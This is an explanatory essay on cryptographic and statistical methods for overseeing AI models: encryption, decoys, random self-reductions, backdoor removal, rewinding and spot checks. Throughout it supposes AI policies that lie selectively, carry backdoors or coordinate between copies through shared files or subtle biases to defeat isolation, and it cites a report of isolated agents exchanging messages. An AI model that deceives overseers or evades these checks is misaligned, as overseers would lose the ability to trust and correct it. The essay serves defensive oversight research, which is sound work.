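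Work on encrypted language models mostly uses CKKS, a scheme that encrypts whole lists of approximate real numbers. According to *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025), a server using CKKS can run any algorithm made up of additions, multiplications and rotations of these lists. Language models also use exponentials and divisions, which developers replace with polynomials or repeated simple steps.

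A private query to a language model then goes as follows, in the set-up of Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*:

1. The user creates a secret key, which she keeps, and evaluation keys, which she sends to the server.
2. She turns her prompt into lists of numbers and encrypts them.
3. The server runs the model. It can read the model's weights, but the prompt and every intermediate result that depends on it stay encrypted.
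4. The server returns an encrypted result, which she decrypts.

In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) prove under standard assumptions that a server of this kind can't feasibly distinguish what it receives from encryptions of zero. The server does learn the length of the prompt and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to generate. Their result doesn't contradict the one-oracle theorem, because a server with unlimited time could find the secret key.

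### Encryption blinds the host but not the policy

It might seem that an AI running on encrypted input can't recognise a target question, since nobody without the key can read it. But the defining property of homomorphic encryption is

Decrypt(Evaluate(f, Encrypt(x))) = f(x).

If f is a trained network, the user gets the same answer the network would have given to the unencrypted question, even if that answer is a lie.

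Suppose the city engineer consults a network that gives true verdicts on bridge designs, except that it passes every bridge that is about to be built. Somewhere in the network's calculations, a number c is 1 for such bridges and 0 for others. The output is in effect

c × (safe) + (1 − c) × (true verdict).

Under encryption, the server computes c and the output in encrypted form and can read neither. When the engineer decrypts the output, she finds "safe" for the same bridges as before.

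The *host*, whoever operates the machine, is a different party from the policy that the machine runs. Encryption makes all prompts of the same length look alike to the host, but it doesn't change δ, the distance between targets and decoys as they appear to the policy. With homomorphic encryption, the server handles a disguised input but still computes f at x. In the logarithm scheme, by contrast, B applies f to the disguised number 8 and never to the original number 9.

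Kanpak and Unat's system shows a program acting on information that its host lacks. To generate text, the server must choose each new token and feed it back into the model. It calculates an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all the others, then multiplies this list by the model's table of tokens. This passes the chosen token to the next step without revealing it to the server.

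They also compared the tokens that a small model, nanoGPT, generated with and without encryption. For each prompt length from 40 to 52 tokens, they generated two tokens. The tokens matched at every length except 48, where the first one differed. The models had random weights, so this tested the arithmetic, not anything a trained model might conceal. Such mismatches come from approximation errors, typically when two tokens have nearly equal scores, and there is no reason to expect them to occur more often when a model is lying.

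Encryption can stop a host from interfering by hand. If the vendor in the earlier example had to read each tax filing and change the fraud-screening result itself, encrypting the filings would prevent it. But encryption doesn't stop a model with a built-in list of favoured taxpayers from always clearing them, because the vendor doesn't have to read anything.

One objection is that an AI agent could itself be the host. The engineer could give an agent an encrypted bridge design and ask it to run a fixed program that calculates stresses. The agent's policy would receive only the encrypted file, so it couldn't tell this bridge from any other with a file of the same size. This hides the question from the AI, but the stress program produces the verdict, and the agent does only what a rented server could do. If the engineer wants the AI's judgement on, say, whether a soil survey looks trustworthy,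 the AI's network has to process the survey's contents. Running that network under encryption brings back the original problem.

She could ask the AI to write its judgement as a program before it sees her bridge, and then run the program privately. The AI might include a condition that picks out bridges like hers, but she could at least read the program and test it on as many designs as she liked before relying on it.

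An agent acting as host might also ignore the program and return an encrypted "safe". Kanpak and Unat, like Fan and colleagues, assume the server follows the protocol, so their guarantees don't cover this. But the agent wouldn't know which bridge it was approving, and the engineer could catch it by including encrypted designs she knows are bad.

### What encrypted language models cost in 2026

Encrypted inference works but is slow. Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, on an encrypted input of 128 tokens using a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. One pass through the model's 32 layers took 366.4 seconds. An earlier method, which they adapted to the same model and hardware, took 1,651.9 seconds. Much of that time went to converting the model's unencrypted weights into a form that could be multiplied with encrypted data. Fan and colleagues'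 method reuses more of these conversions.

Writing an answer takes longer because the model produces it one token at a time. *Cachemir* (2026), a system tested on GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3-8B, stores encrypted results from earlier tokens so that the server doesn't have to recalculate them. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that non-linear operations still take up more than 70% of the time *Cachemir* needs for each new token. One such operation requires many exponentials and then one division. The encryption scheme CKKS handles the exponentials efficiently because it works on whole lists of numbers, but it is slow at the division. A second scheme, TFHE, works on one number at a time. In one example, the operation took 44.1 seconds with CKKS alone, 57.9 seconds with TFHE alone, and 22.2 seconds with CKKS for the exponentials and TFHE for the division. Yu and colleagues chose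 between the schemes for each operation and generated text 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as *Cachemir*.

In most of these systems, the user has to stay online to decrypt the scores for each new token, choose one and send it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat estimate that generating 16 tokens with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, would keep the user online for 4.72 hours. Their own system generates the tokens on the server without the user's involvement. On one H100, the first token took 1.29 hours and later ones took 544 seconds each. For Llama-3-8B, they project at least 0.44 hours per token after the first.

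Yu and colleagues report that their method raises a model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 1.4% on average, compared with 116% for an earlier system that combined the same two schemes. The slowdown and loss of accuracy from encryption matter to someone who doesn't trust the host. Faster encryption wouldn't help an overseer who distrusts the policy, and more accurate encryption would only reproduce the policy more faithfully.

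### InstaHide

A different approach is to disguise the input and let a network process the disguised version directly, without any special arithmetic. In *InstaHide*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) tried this for training images and took the name from the instance-hiding schemes of Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian. They wanted to let hospitals, for example, train a shared network without showing each other their patients' scans.

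InstaHide disguises an image by first blending it with several others, such as one more private image and two from a large public collection. It then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. The values are centred on zero, so about half are already negative before this step. Every disguised version uses a new blend and new flips. Networks trained on the disguised images were almost as accurate as networks trained on the originals.

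Huang and colleagues knew that blending alone was insecure. An attacker can compare the blend with each public image separately, and those that went into it stand out. With a million public images, this takes only a few million steps, while trying every combination of three would take about 10¹⁸ attempts. The sign flips were supposed to block this attack.

The sign flips imitate a method from classic instance hiding, in which A adds a random bit to each bit of her input. Each resulting bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the original bit was, so the result reveals nothing about the input. A random sign flip hides only a pixel's sign. A pixel with value 0.3 becomes 0.3 or −0.3, which a pixel with value 0.8 never could, so anyone can recover the pixel's magnitude by taking the absolute value.

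Huang and colleagues argued that recovering the images would require solving a hard computational problem, though they didn't claim that InstaHide was as strong as standard encryption. They published 5,000 disguised images made from 100 private ones as a challenge for attackers, and InstaHide won a Bell Labs Prize. Later in 2020, Carlini, Deng and colleagues recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private images (*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*).

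They began by taking absolute values. Then they trained a neural network to judge whether two disguised images came from the same original, and used it to sort the 5,000 images into groups. Each original had been disguised about 50 times with different blends, so they could treat each group as a system of noisy equations and solve for the shared original. Blending in more images made the attack stronger. A second attack, which assumes the attacker has the public images, usually needed only one disguised version. Huang and colleagues added a note to their paper acknowledging that their security analysis might need revision.

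Carlini and colleagues also proved limits on disguises of this general kind. Suppose networks can learn from the disguised images whether the original shows an animal, whether it was taken outdoors, and many other unrelated properties. The disguised images must then retain some information about each property, and an attacker can combine this information to tell the disguised versions of two images apart. The more accurate the networks are, the more reliably the attacker can do this.

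This limit matters for hiding questions from an AI because a disguise like InstaHide's, if it worked, would hide the input from the network itself, which homomorphic encryption does not do. But a network that can answer correctly about x from a disguised version has received information about x. The logarithm scheme avoids this because B never answers the question about x, and only A can work out that answer from B's reply.

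## How hiding the question limits selective lying

As the multiplication example showed, an instance-hiding scheme doesn't show A when a reply is false, a problem that Beaver and colleagues set out to solve. A could demand a proof of every reply, but this requires a function with a precise mathematical definition. Or she could rely on hiding x, since an oracle that can't recognise x can't choose to lie only about x. This protection is weaker and statistical, but it also works with an oracle that can only answer questions.

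### Proofs about a hidden question

In an *instance-hiding proof system*, A either gets a value for f(x) or rejects the provers' replies. If the provers are honest, she almost always gets the correct value. Even if they cheat, the chance that she accepts a wrong value is negligible, and no single prover learns more about x than its length.

For a yes-or-no function of n bits, Beaver and colleagues use n + 1 pairs of provers. A draws a random line through x, as in the basic scheme, and sends a different point on the line to each pair. One prover in each pair replies with the polynomial's value at that point, and the two then prove to A that it is correct. If she accepts all the proofs, she combines the values to get f(x). The odd-or-even function on three bits would need eight provers instead of four.

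A can check a pair's claim by questioning the two provers separately. In one version, the first prover writes out a long calculation, including every entry it looked up in an enormous table. A picks one of these entries at random and asks the second prover for its value. If the first prover made up entries to suit its calculation, the two may contradict each other. A single check might only rarely catch a false claim, so A repeats it many times. The provers must not communicate, because they could then agree on a false story or combine their points to work out x.

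A yes-or-no function has a multi-prover instance-hiding proof system exactly when every "yes" and every "no" has a proof that can be checked in exponential time. Ordinary multi-oracle instance-hiding schemes exist for every function, so requiring proofs excludes some functions, but many of those that remain are far too hard to compute in practice. The range of functions is much narrower with a single prover. *Instance-Hiding Proof Systems* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1993) shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a function has a one-prover system that is also zero-knowledge exactly when it has a one-oracle instance-hiding scheme and can be computed with a polynomial amount of memory.

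An engineer could use these proofs for a stress calculation. But nobody has defined a question like "is this soil survey trustworthy?" as a calculation, so there she has only the AI's answers and whatever she can infer from its record.

### How far two lying rates can differ

Suppose a policy lies with probability ℓ(v) when it receives the input v. Its lying rate on targets is the average of ℓ(v) over P, the distribution of inputs for targets. Its rate on decoys is the average over Q, the distribution for decoys. The difference between them is

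Σ (P(v) − Q(v)) × ℓ(v) ≤ δ.

Inputs that are more common among decoys can only lower this sum. For the other inputs, ℓ(v) is at most 1, so the sum can't be more than the total amount by which P exceeds Q, which is δ. A policy reaches this limit by always lying on inputs that are more common among targets and never lying on the rest.

In the earlier example, 70% of targets and 40% of decoys mentioned a deadline. A policy that lies whenever a question mentions a deadline would lie about 70% of targets, but an overseer who knows the decoys' answers would soon notice that it also lies about 40% of decoys. If it lies about only a tenth of the questions with deadlines, it lies about 4% of decoys and 7% of targets. With deadlines as its only clue, its rate of lying about targets can be at most 1.75 times its rate for decoys, so it can't keep the second rate low without keeping the first low too.

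Now suppose 30% of targets contain a phrase that never appears in a decoy. δ is still 0.3, but the policy can lie about 30% of targets without lying about any decoys. An overseer who can't remove every difference should therefore first remove details that appear only in targets.

The bound limits only selective lying, so a policy that lies about a fifth of all questions satisfies it even when δ is 0. To catch that policy, the overseer has to measure its average error. If it answers 300 randomly chosen decoys correctly, she can be about 95% confident that it lies about fewer than 1% of decoys in general. If δ is 0.02, its lying rate on targets is then below 3%. Without hiding, the policy could answer every decoy correctly and still lie about targets.

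This reasoning has several premises:

- P and Q must cover everything the policy receives. If the engineer sends decoys at night and targets during office hours, and the policy sees a timestamp, a δ calculated from the wording alone is too low.
- The same policy must answer both kinds of question. If the developer retrains the AI after the test, its old error rate may no longer apply.
- The input must settle whether an answer is true. Suppose a bridge's safety depends on whether the mill delivered the right steel, which the documents don't mention. A policy that always answers "safe" could then be wrong about 2% of old bridges and 20% of new ones, even if the two sets of documents look exactly alike.

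The overseer also needs a value for δ, which for questions in ordinary language she can only estimate by experiment.

### From the average question to every question

A random self-reduction gives a stronger guarantee because it covers every input, including the one on which the policy has the most incentive to lie. Suppose the policy answers a fraction ε of uniformly random queries wrongly, and the overseer makes k queries, each uniformly random on its own. Each reply is wrong with probability ε, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most kε. If none is wrong, she calculates the right answer. With ε = 1% and k = 3, the chance of a wrong result is at most 3% for every input x.

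Suppose a policy can compute all 121 products in the modulo 11 example but always lies about 3 × 5. Its average error is 1/121, or about 0.8%. If A asks for 3 × 5 directly, she always gets a lie. If she uses the three-query scheme, she gets a wrong result for 3 × 5 only when her random direction is (0, 0), which has probability 1/121. For any other product, she gets a wrong result when one of her three queries happens to be (3, 5), which has probability 3/121, or about 2.5%. The scheme therefore spreads the errors over all the products, and A is more likely to get 3 × 5 right than any other product.

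She can reduce the error further by repeating the scheme with new random directions and taking the most common result. If each run is wrong 3% of the time and the policy treats the runs separately, the majority of three runs is wrong less than 0.3% of the time. Feigenbaum and Fortnow state more generally that if each run is right at least three quarters of the time, 24t runs reduce the chance of error to at most 2⁻ᵗ, so 240 runs reduce it to less than one in a thousand.

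The kε bound fails if the overseer measures ε on the wrong questions. For example, if she tests only multiplication of small numbers, a policy might answer perfectly and then lie about larger ones, which the scheme will also ask about. If the distribution of each query is within δ of the distribution she tested, the bound becomes k(ε + δ).

Each reply must also depend only on its own query. A policy that sees all three points in one conversation can work out that A wants 3 × 5 and lie only then, even if it never lies when it sees one point at a time.

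The function f also needs the right structure, because three truthful replies can still give the wrong result if f isn't quadratic along the line. The number of queries, k, must also be small compared with 1/ε, where ε is the average error. The basic scheme for 100-bit inputs makes 101 queries, so an average error of 1% gives no guarantee. To guarantee an overall error of at most 3%, the average error would have to be about 0.03%.

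### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues use random self-reductions against *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours, such as always clearing certain taxpayers, that a model's developer can exploit. A developer can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that finding it would require breaking standard encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues remove backdoors without looking for them, which they compare to washing your hands to get rid of germs you can't see.

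A program that adds and subtracts modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs illustrates the idea. To add x and y, you choose a random u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two results. The chance of an error across the three calls is at most about 45%. Because this is below half, repeating the process and taking the most common result gives the right answer.

The example works because the errors fall at random. A program that errs selectively could give a wrong answer whenever the first number is 3. It would be wrong on only one input in n but would spoil every attempt to calculate 3 + y, because the first call contains x undisguised. To guard against this, you could ask for (x + r) + (y + s) and r + s, with new random numbers r and s, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each query is uniformly random on its own. The methods that Goldwasser and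 colleagues then develop for linear functions and polynomials meet this stricter condition.

Suppose the tax due is close to a linear function of the n numbers on a filing. A vendor supplies a model that is accurate for most filings but may be corrupt for one particular filing, x\*. The tax authority can get a safe answer for x\* as follows:

1. It picks two random filings on a straight line with x\*, in such a way that each of them, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all possible filings.
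2. It asks the model for the tax due on both.
3. It extends the straight line through the two answers to x\*.
4. It repeats this several times and takes the median.

The difficulty in the first step is spacing the points. If the possible filings form a 100-dimensional ball centred on x\*, a uniformly random filing has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being within half a radius of x\*, but a filing picked evenly along a radius would be there half the time. The vendor could corrupt that whole inner region with almost no effect on the model's average accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore work out how to space the points so that each has the right distribution.

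Extending the line to x\* also magnifies small errors. The basic guarantee allows the error to grow by a factor of 20n, so if a filing contains 50 numbers and the model is within $1 on most filings, the answer for x\* is only guaranteed to be within $1,000. With some correctly labelled filings, and assuming that any noise in the true values is harmless, the factor becomes proportional to n⁰·⁹ instead of n. The vendor then also can't push the average answer for x\* up or down.

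The basic method needs no labelled filings, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas training a new linear model takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. A similar method works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on a line. The model must be inaccurate on less than 1/(20d) of inputs. By the kε bound, all d + 1 points then avoid the bad inputs at least 90% of the time, so those inputs are unlikely to corrupt the median. But the magnification of small errors grows very quickly with the degree.

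For some yes-or-no functions of bits, including shallow decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues can build a complete clean model. These functions combine a limited number of patterns, such as whether an odd number of bits 2, 5 and 9 are 1, and each pattern has a substantial weight. A model that is accurate enough on average must contain all these patterns, wherever its errors are. The defender finds the patterns by querying the model, then measures their weights using her own labelled data, so the vendor's choices have almost no influence on the result.

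The defender can check the model's average accuracy with random labelled examples, but she usually has to assume that the truth has the right structure. The methods also need the inputs to be uniformly distributed over a known set. Some assumption about structure is unavoidable, because without structure, the truth's value at one input reveals nothing about its value at another, and querying the model is no better than collecting new examples.

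The methods give roughly the answer that a clean model would have given about x\*, which isn't guaranteed to be correct. If x\* is an exception to a linear rule, they discard an honest model's correct answer just as they would discard a lie.

Goldwasser and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work for real systems. The methods are still hard to apply to their own example of tax fraud, since there is no obvious way to draw a line through a street address. The defender could instead ask about slightly altered versions of the filing and combine the answers, a technique called *randomised smoothing*. This can help against small malicious changes to an input, but a vendor who wants to favour one taxpayer can corrupt the answers for every filing that resembles hers without noticeably affecting average accuracy.

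### Mixing one target with decoys

An overseer can use decoys even when a question has no mathematical structure. Suppose she shows the policy one target and t decoys in random order, and rejects all the answers if any decoy's answer is wrong. The policy can lie about the target undetected only if it lies about the target and no other question. If the questions all look alike, the chance of this is at most 1/(t + 1). If the target's distribution differs from the decoys' by δ, the chance is at most 1/(t + 1) + δ.

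This limits how often the policy lies undetected, but not how likely an accepted answer is to be false. A policy that always lies about one question in a batch of 100 passes the check 1% of the time, and whenever it passes, its answer to the target question is a lie. The overseer is protected because she catches the policy the other 99% of the time. If she stops using it the first time she catches it, it will have told an average of 1/99 undetected lies. If she keeps using it, the undetected lies will add up.

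She could also show each question in a separate context. Suppose the policy lies about a fraction b of decoys. Its lying rate on targets is at most b + δ, and it answers all t decoys truthfully with probability (1 − b)ᵗ. The chance of an undetected lie about the target is therefore at most

(b + δ)(1 − b)ᵗ.

The table shows this bound for the value of b that suits the policy best.

| Decoys | δ = 0 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.05 |
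|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.37% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

When δ is 0, 100 decoys in separate contexts reduce the risk to 0.37%, compared with about 1% when the policy receives all the questions together. A policy that receives the whole batch can make sure it lies exactly once. In separate contexts it can't coordinate its answers, so it sometimes lies about several questions and sometimes about none.

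When δ is above 0, extra decoys stop helping once t reaches 1/δ. From then on, the policy does best by lying only when it sees something that identifies the target. With δ = 0.05, this could be a detail that appears in 5% of targets and in no decoys. A thousand decoys without that detail are no better than 20, so the overseer should work on making the decoys more realistic.

### Delegating a calculation to an untrusted computer

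Cryptographers have used decoys to check the work of rented computers. Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010), in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, consider a client who wants a worker to run a program F on her input x. The worker might make up the result to save effort. In their simplest scheme, x is drawn at random from a known distribution. The client draws a decoy r from the same distribution in advance and computes F(r) herself. She then sends x and r in random order and accepts the result for x only if the result for r is correct. With one decoy, the worker can cheat successfully at most half the time.

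If x isn't random, the worker may recognise it, so the client encrypts x and uses an encryption of zeros as the decoy. The worker runs F on both without decrypting them, and can cheat successfully with probability only negligibly above one half. If it could lie about x much more often than about the decoy, someone could use it to tell the two encryptions apart, which the encryption is supposed to make infeasible.

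Encryption also lets the client send the target x many times, because each encrypted copy looks different. Suppose she mixes ten copies of x with ten decoys, and accepts only if all the decoys' results are correct and all the copies of x give the same result. To get a wrong answer for x accepted, the worker has to lie about exactly those ten copies. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten items from 20, so any guess will almost certainly fail. With one copy of x and 19 decoys, the worker would succeed up to 1 time in 20. An overseer whose questions are readable can't easily do this, because ten copies of the same bridge design would stand out.

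Preparing a decoy takes as much work as running F, so the client wants to reuse her decoys. But if the worker learns which items were decoys, it can answer those correctly next time and lie about everything else. Chung and colleagues prevent this by encrypting the whole exchange a second time. The worker may still learn something about the decoys if it finds out that the client has rejected a result, so she must either keep her decisions secret or prepare new decoys after each rejection. In another version, she also delegates the preparation, which requires exchanging four more messages in advance. An overseer who retrains an AI whenever she catches it lying about a decoy could reveal the same kind of information.

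These schemes require secure homomorphic encryption, a worker with limited computing power, and a program F that the client can specify exactly. They guarantee only that the worker ran F, so if F is a dishonest network, the client still receives its lies.

### Traps in quantum computations

A client who rents a quantum computer has a similar problem, since she may have no practical way to check the result on an ordinary computer. *Unconditionally Verifiable Blind Quantum Computation* (Fitzsimons and Kashefi, 2012) describes a way for her to hide both her data and her calculation from the server, and to use this secrecy to test it.

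The client prepares single *qubits*, the quantum counterparts of bits, and sends them to the server. The server links them together and measures them one at a time, at angles the client specifies. She has given each qubit a secret random rotation and adjusts the angles to compensate, so the angles look random to the server. She surrounds some qubits, called *traps*, with dummy qubits that don't link to their neighbours. Each trap therefore takes no part in the calculation, and she knows what result its measurement should give. The server can't tell a trap from any other qubit. *Optimizing Resource Costs* (2026), a guide to this kind of protocol, says the purpose is to prevent the server from "cheating selectively".

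A single trap gives very little protection. A server that falsifies one measurement at random among 100 qubits hits the trap only 1% of the time. For a calculation on m qubits with a non-quantum result, Fitzsimons and Kashefi prove that the chance of accepting a wrong result is at most 1 − 1/m, or 99% in this case. Unlike the decoy scheme, which had one target among many tests, this scheme has one test among many targets, and a single false measurement could ruin the whole calculation.

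They solve this by turning a fixed fraction c of the qubits into traps and encoding the calculation with an error-correcting code. Because of the code, the server must falsify at least d measurements to change the result unnoticed. The chance of accepting a wrong result is then at most (1 − c)ᵈ. If a third of the qubits are traps and d is 20, this is about 0.03%. The code creates a margin for error that the original calculation didn't have. It isn't clear how an engineer could do the same for a question about the bridge with 400 joints.

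Traps also make the calculation larger. According to *Securing Quantum Computations in the NISQ Era* (2020), the first protocol of this kind needed qubits in proportion to the square of the calculation's size, and later designs reduced this to a constant multiple of the size. A simpler approach keeps the traps out of the calculation and alternates ordinary runs with test runs. *Experimental verification of quantum computations* (2013) reports a laboratory demonstration that mixed the two in random order. The server couldn't tell them apart, and the risk of a wrong result depended on the number of runs of each kind and the number of qubits.

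Fitzsimons and Kashefi don't assume any limit on the server's computing power, but the client must be able to prepare single qubits reliably, and the server must get no information about her random choices except through the protocol. One server can then receive every qubit and store the entire exchange, because even all the messages together don't reveal where the traps are. An overseer who relies on points along a line, by contrast, must keep the policy from receiving two of them together.

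## Separate copies, rewinding and checks the model cannot foresee

Schemes with several oracles need the oracles to be unable to communicate, but an overseer usually has only one model. She can open several conversations with it and put one query in each. Whether these conversations count as separate oracles depends on what they have in common.

### One model in several conversations

The conversations share the model's weights and therefore its policy. This is harmless because sharing weights is equivalent to agreeing on a strategy in advance, which the line and curve schemes allow.

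Suppose a policy learned the rule "lie about 3 × 5" during training, as in the multiplication example. The overseer picks the direction of the line after training, so nothing in the weights connects any single point with (3, 5).

The kε bound holds even though copies of one model make the same mistakes, because it only adds up the chances of error in each query and doesn't require the errors to be independent. When the overseer repeats the scheme, her fresh coin tosses make the runs independent, as long as every conversation starts from the same state.

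Copies of one model are less suited to the two-oracle scheme that forbids the oracles to coordinate, even beforehand, because anything in one copy's weights is also in the other's.

Separation fails when information about one query reaches another conversation, for example through a memory feature, a shared folder or a direct message. If one copy saves its point to a shared file, any other copy that reads the file can work out the overseer's input. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages.

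The overseer can also carry messages between copies without noticing. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can bias the probabilities it reports by amounts too small to affect who wins. The information these biases reveal about a hidden variable can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They study what reaches the judge, but one copy could use a similar method to pass its query to another if the overseer pasted its answers into the other's conversation.

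### Restoring a saved state

An overseer who controls the machine a model runs on can save the model's complete state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. The model then has no record of the first question. Guan and colleagues call a proof that uses this power a *rewindable interactive proof*.

Suppose a model adds up the weights of 1,000 bridge components and reports a total that is 30 tonnes too high. The engineer doesn't want to read all the running totals. She could pick line 412, ask for the running totals before and after it, and check that they differ by the weight on that line. If she asks for both in one conversation, the model can make up two numbers that differ by the right amount. So she does this instead:

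1. She saves the model's state once it has finished its calculation.
2. She asks for the running total before line 412.
3. She restores the saved state.
4. She asks for the running total after line 412.

The model now has a fixed answer for each line, whatever else she asks, as if it had written out the whole column before she chose a line. The column starts at 0 and ends at a false total, so at least one line must fail the check.

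One bad line in 1,000 would still be hard to find. Guan and colleagues therefore make the model encode its record of the calculation with an error-correcting code, so that the encoded versions of any two different records differ in a large share of their positions. A few questions are then enough to expose a false record.

The saved state has to include any random numbers the model will use, or the model could answer the same question differently after each restoration. With that condition met, one rewound model can replace several provers, because Guan and colleagues prove that any protocol for non-communicating provers also works with one rewindable prover, with the same chance of error. The overseer labels each query with the prover it is for and restores the model between queries. The same method would let one model act as all 101 oracles in an instance-hiding scheme, because it never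 has two of the points in memory at once.

As Guan and colleagues emphasise, all this fails if the model has storage that the overseer doesn't rewind. A model that can write to a disk or post to a website could record "she asked about line 412" and read the note after she restores its state. Even a clock might help it, since a later time would suggest she had already asked something else.

### Cross-examining an independent copy

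An overseer who can't save and restore a model's state could instead ask a second copy one of her questions, chosen at random, and compare the answers, much as A does with each pair of provers in Beaver and colleagues' proofs.

This comparison is much weaker than rewinding. Suppose a rewindable proof uses 64 questions and accepts a false claim at most a third of the time. With two copies instead, Guan and colleagues' bound on the chance of accepting a false claim rises to 1 − (2/3)/64, or about 99%, because the second copy might contradict the first on only one of the 64 questions. The overseer would need about 440 repetitions, with new copies each time, to bring the bound below 1%.

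Debate can use independent copies for a different purpose. Holland and colleagues restate a protocol by Brown-Cohen and others in which debater A goes through a long computation and reports, at each step, the probability that the result is a 1. For example, A might report a 0.4 probability that a human judge would answer "yes" to some question. The debaters then need a random number to settle the step, and neither should be able to rig it.

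A gets a number between 0 and 1 from an independent copy of its opponent, B, and B gets one from an independent copy of A. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, which is below 0.4, so the step counts as a "yes". If the two numbers are independent and at least one is evenly distributed, the result is evenly distributed too. If one copy knew the other's number, it could choose its own to get the result it wanted.

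B can stop the debate at any step if it thinks A has misreported a probability. The judge then examines only that step, so this protocol depends on B to find the false report. An overseer who can't rely on an opponent has to choose the checks herself.

### A check the model can recognise

Decoys have to be unrecognisable because the model sees them before it answers, but other checks only have to be unpredictable until the answers are fixed. If a model has already committed to 1,000 answers, the engineer can choose ten at random to check and tell the model which ones they are. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) requires only this second condition.

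The two conditions protect against different kinds of lying. If the engineer checks ten answers out of 1,000, she misses a single lie 99% of the time, and the model can place it where it does the most damage. Decoys can protect a single target, as the earlier bound on undetected lies showed, but only if the target looks like the decoys. She can also use decoys without knowing the answer to the target, while for a spot check she needs the true answer to whichever question she draws.

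Spot checks are therefore most useful when a result depends on many answers and a few errors would not change it. Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result.

Suppose an engineer has 1,001 photographs of welds and wants to know whether most of the welds are sound. An expert would call 701 sound and 300 cracked. To support the false claim that most are cracked, a model would have to misreport at least 201 answers, about a fifth of the total, so ε is about 0.2. Each random check has about a 20% chance of finding a false answer. The chance that every check misses is about a third with five checks (1/ε), about 11% with ten, and about one in a million with 62.

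In general, q checks all miss with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). Each additional 1/ε checks cuts the risk to about 37% of what it was. The total number of answers doesn't matter, so with a million photographs and the same ε, the engineer would still need only 62 checks.

The definition needs care when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the model answers falsely that the ground under a bridge is sand, and the next question is therefore how much weight that kind of sand can bear. A correct answer to this second question doesn't count as another error, even though the question wouldn't have come up if the first answer had been true.

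### Committing to the answers

A model might have to give millions of answers, too many for the overseer to receive. In Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol for robust computations, it commits to them as follows:

1. The model runs the whole computation and records every question it put to the oracle, with the answer.
2. It sends a short *hash*, a kind of fingerprint of the list. Finding two lists with the same hash would take far too long.
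3. It proves that it knows a list with that hash, and that the computation gives the claimed result if the answers on the list are right.
4. The overseer picks 2/ε positions at random. The model reveals those entries and shows that they match the hash.
5. She asks the oracle the same questions and compares the answers.

With 2/ε checks, a list with too many false answers passes at most about 13.5% of the time, and repeating the protocol reduces this further. The hash protects her only against a model with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that work against a model with unlimited computing power, but they require more work from her.

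Robustness is a strong assumption. A bridge that stands only if all 400 of its joints hold isn't robust. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient protocol of this kind exists for arbitrary computations. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy wouldn't help much with the bridge. Suppose the engineer asks 101 inspectors about each joint, and all of them would answer correctly. To hide one bad joint, a model has to misreport 51 of the 40,400 answers. This makes ε about 0.126%, so she needs 2/ε, or about 1,600, checks. Asking one inspector about each joint would take only 400 questions. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

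They also have a protocol that doesn't need robustness, for oracles whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The model commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The overseer picks a random point and asks the oracle a single question to check whether the two polynomials match there. Different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so one false answer anywhere will almost certainly show up. But the oracle has to answer at points that don't correspond to real questions. A formula can extend a database to such points, but a human inspector has no answer for a point between joint 3 and joint 4.

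### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues replace the hash with rewinding. For robust computations, their protocol works even against a model with unlimited computing power. With about 1.8/ε questions to the oracle, a false claim passes at most a third of the time, and repeating the protocol lowers that chance. After a one-time preparation for each computation, the overseer's work depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, and hardly at all on the size of the computation.

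They tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The oracle was a small classifier that takes only six pixels of an image as input and identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Each computation queried it on many random sets of six pixels from one image and reported whether a majority of its answers were a particular digit, such as 5. The number of queries ranged from 256 to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

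The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions, whatever the size of the computation. The formula above explains this, since the median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32, and at 0.31 about 77 checks reduce the chance of missing every false answer to 2⁻⁴¹. For the largest computations, the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

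The test shows that the protocol runs at this scale, but not that it would restrain a dishonest language model. Guan and colleagues report runs with honest provers only, and they chose 50 images for which the computation was robust. They also note that the verifier could have estimated these majorities without a prover by sampling about as many answers. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers in a more complicated way or uses them to choose later questions. Guan and colleagues also did not count the work of restoring the prover's state, although each restoration of a real model requires copying that state.

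### Choosing the checks in advance and keeping them secret

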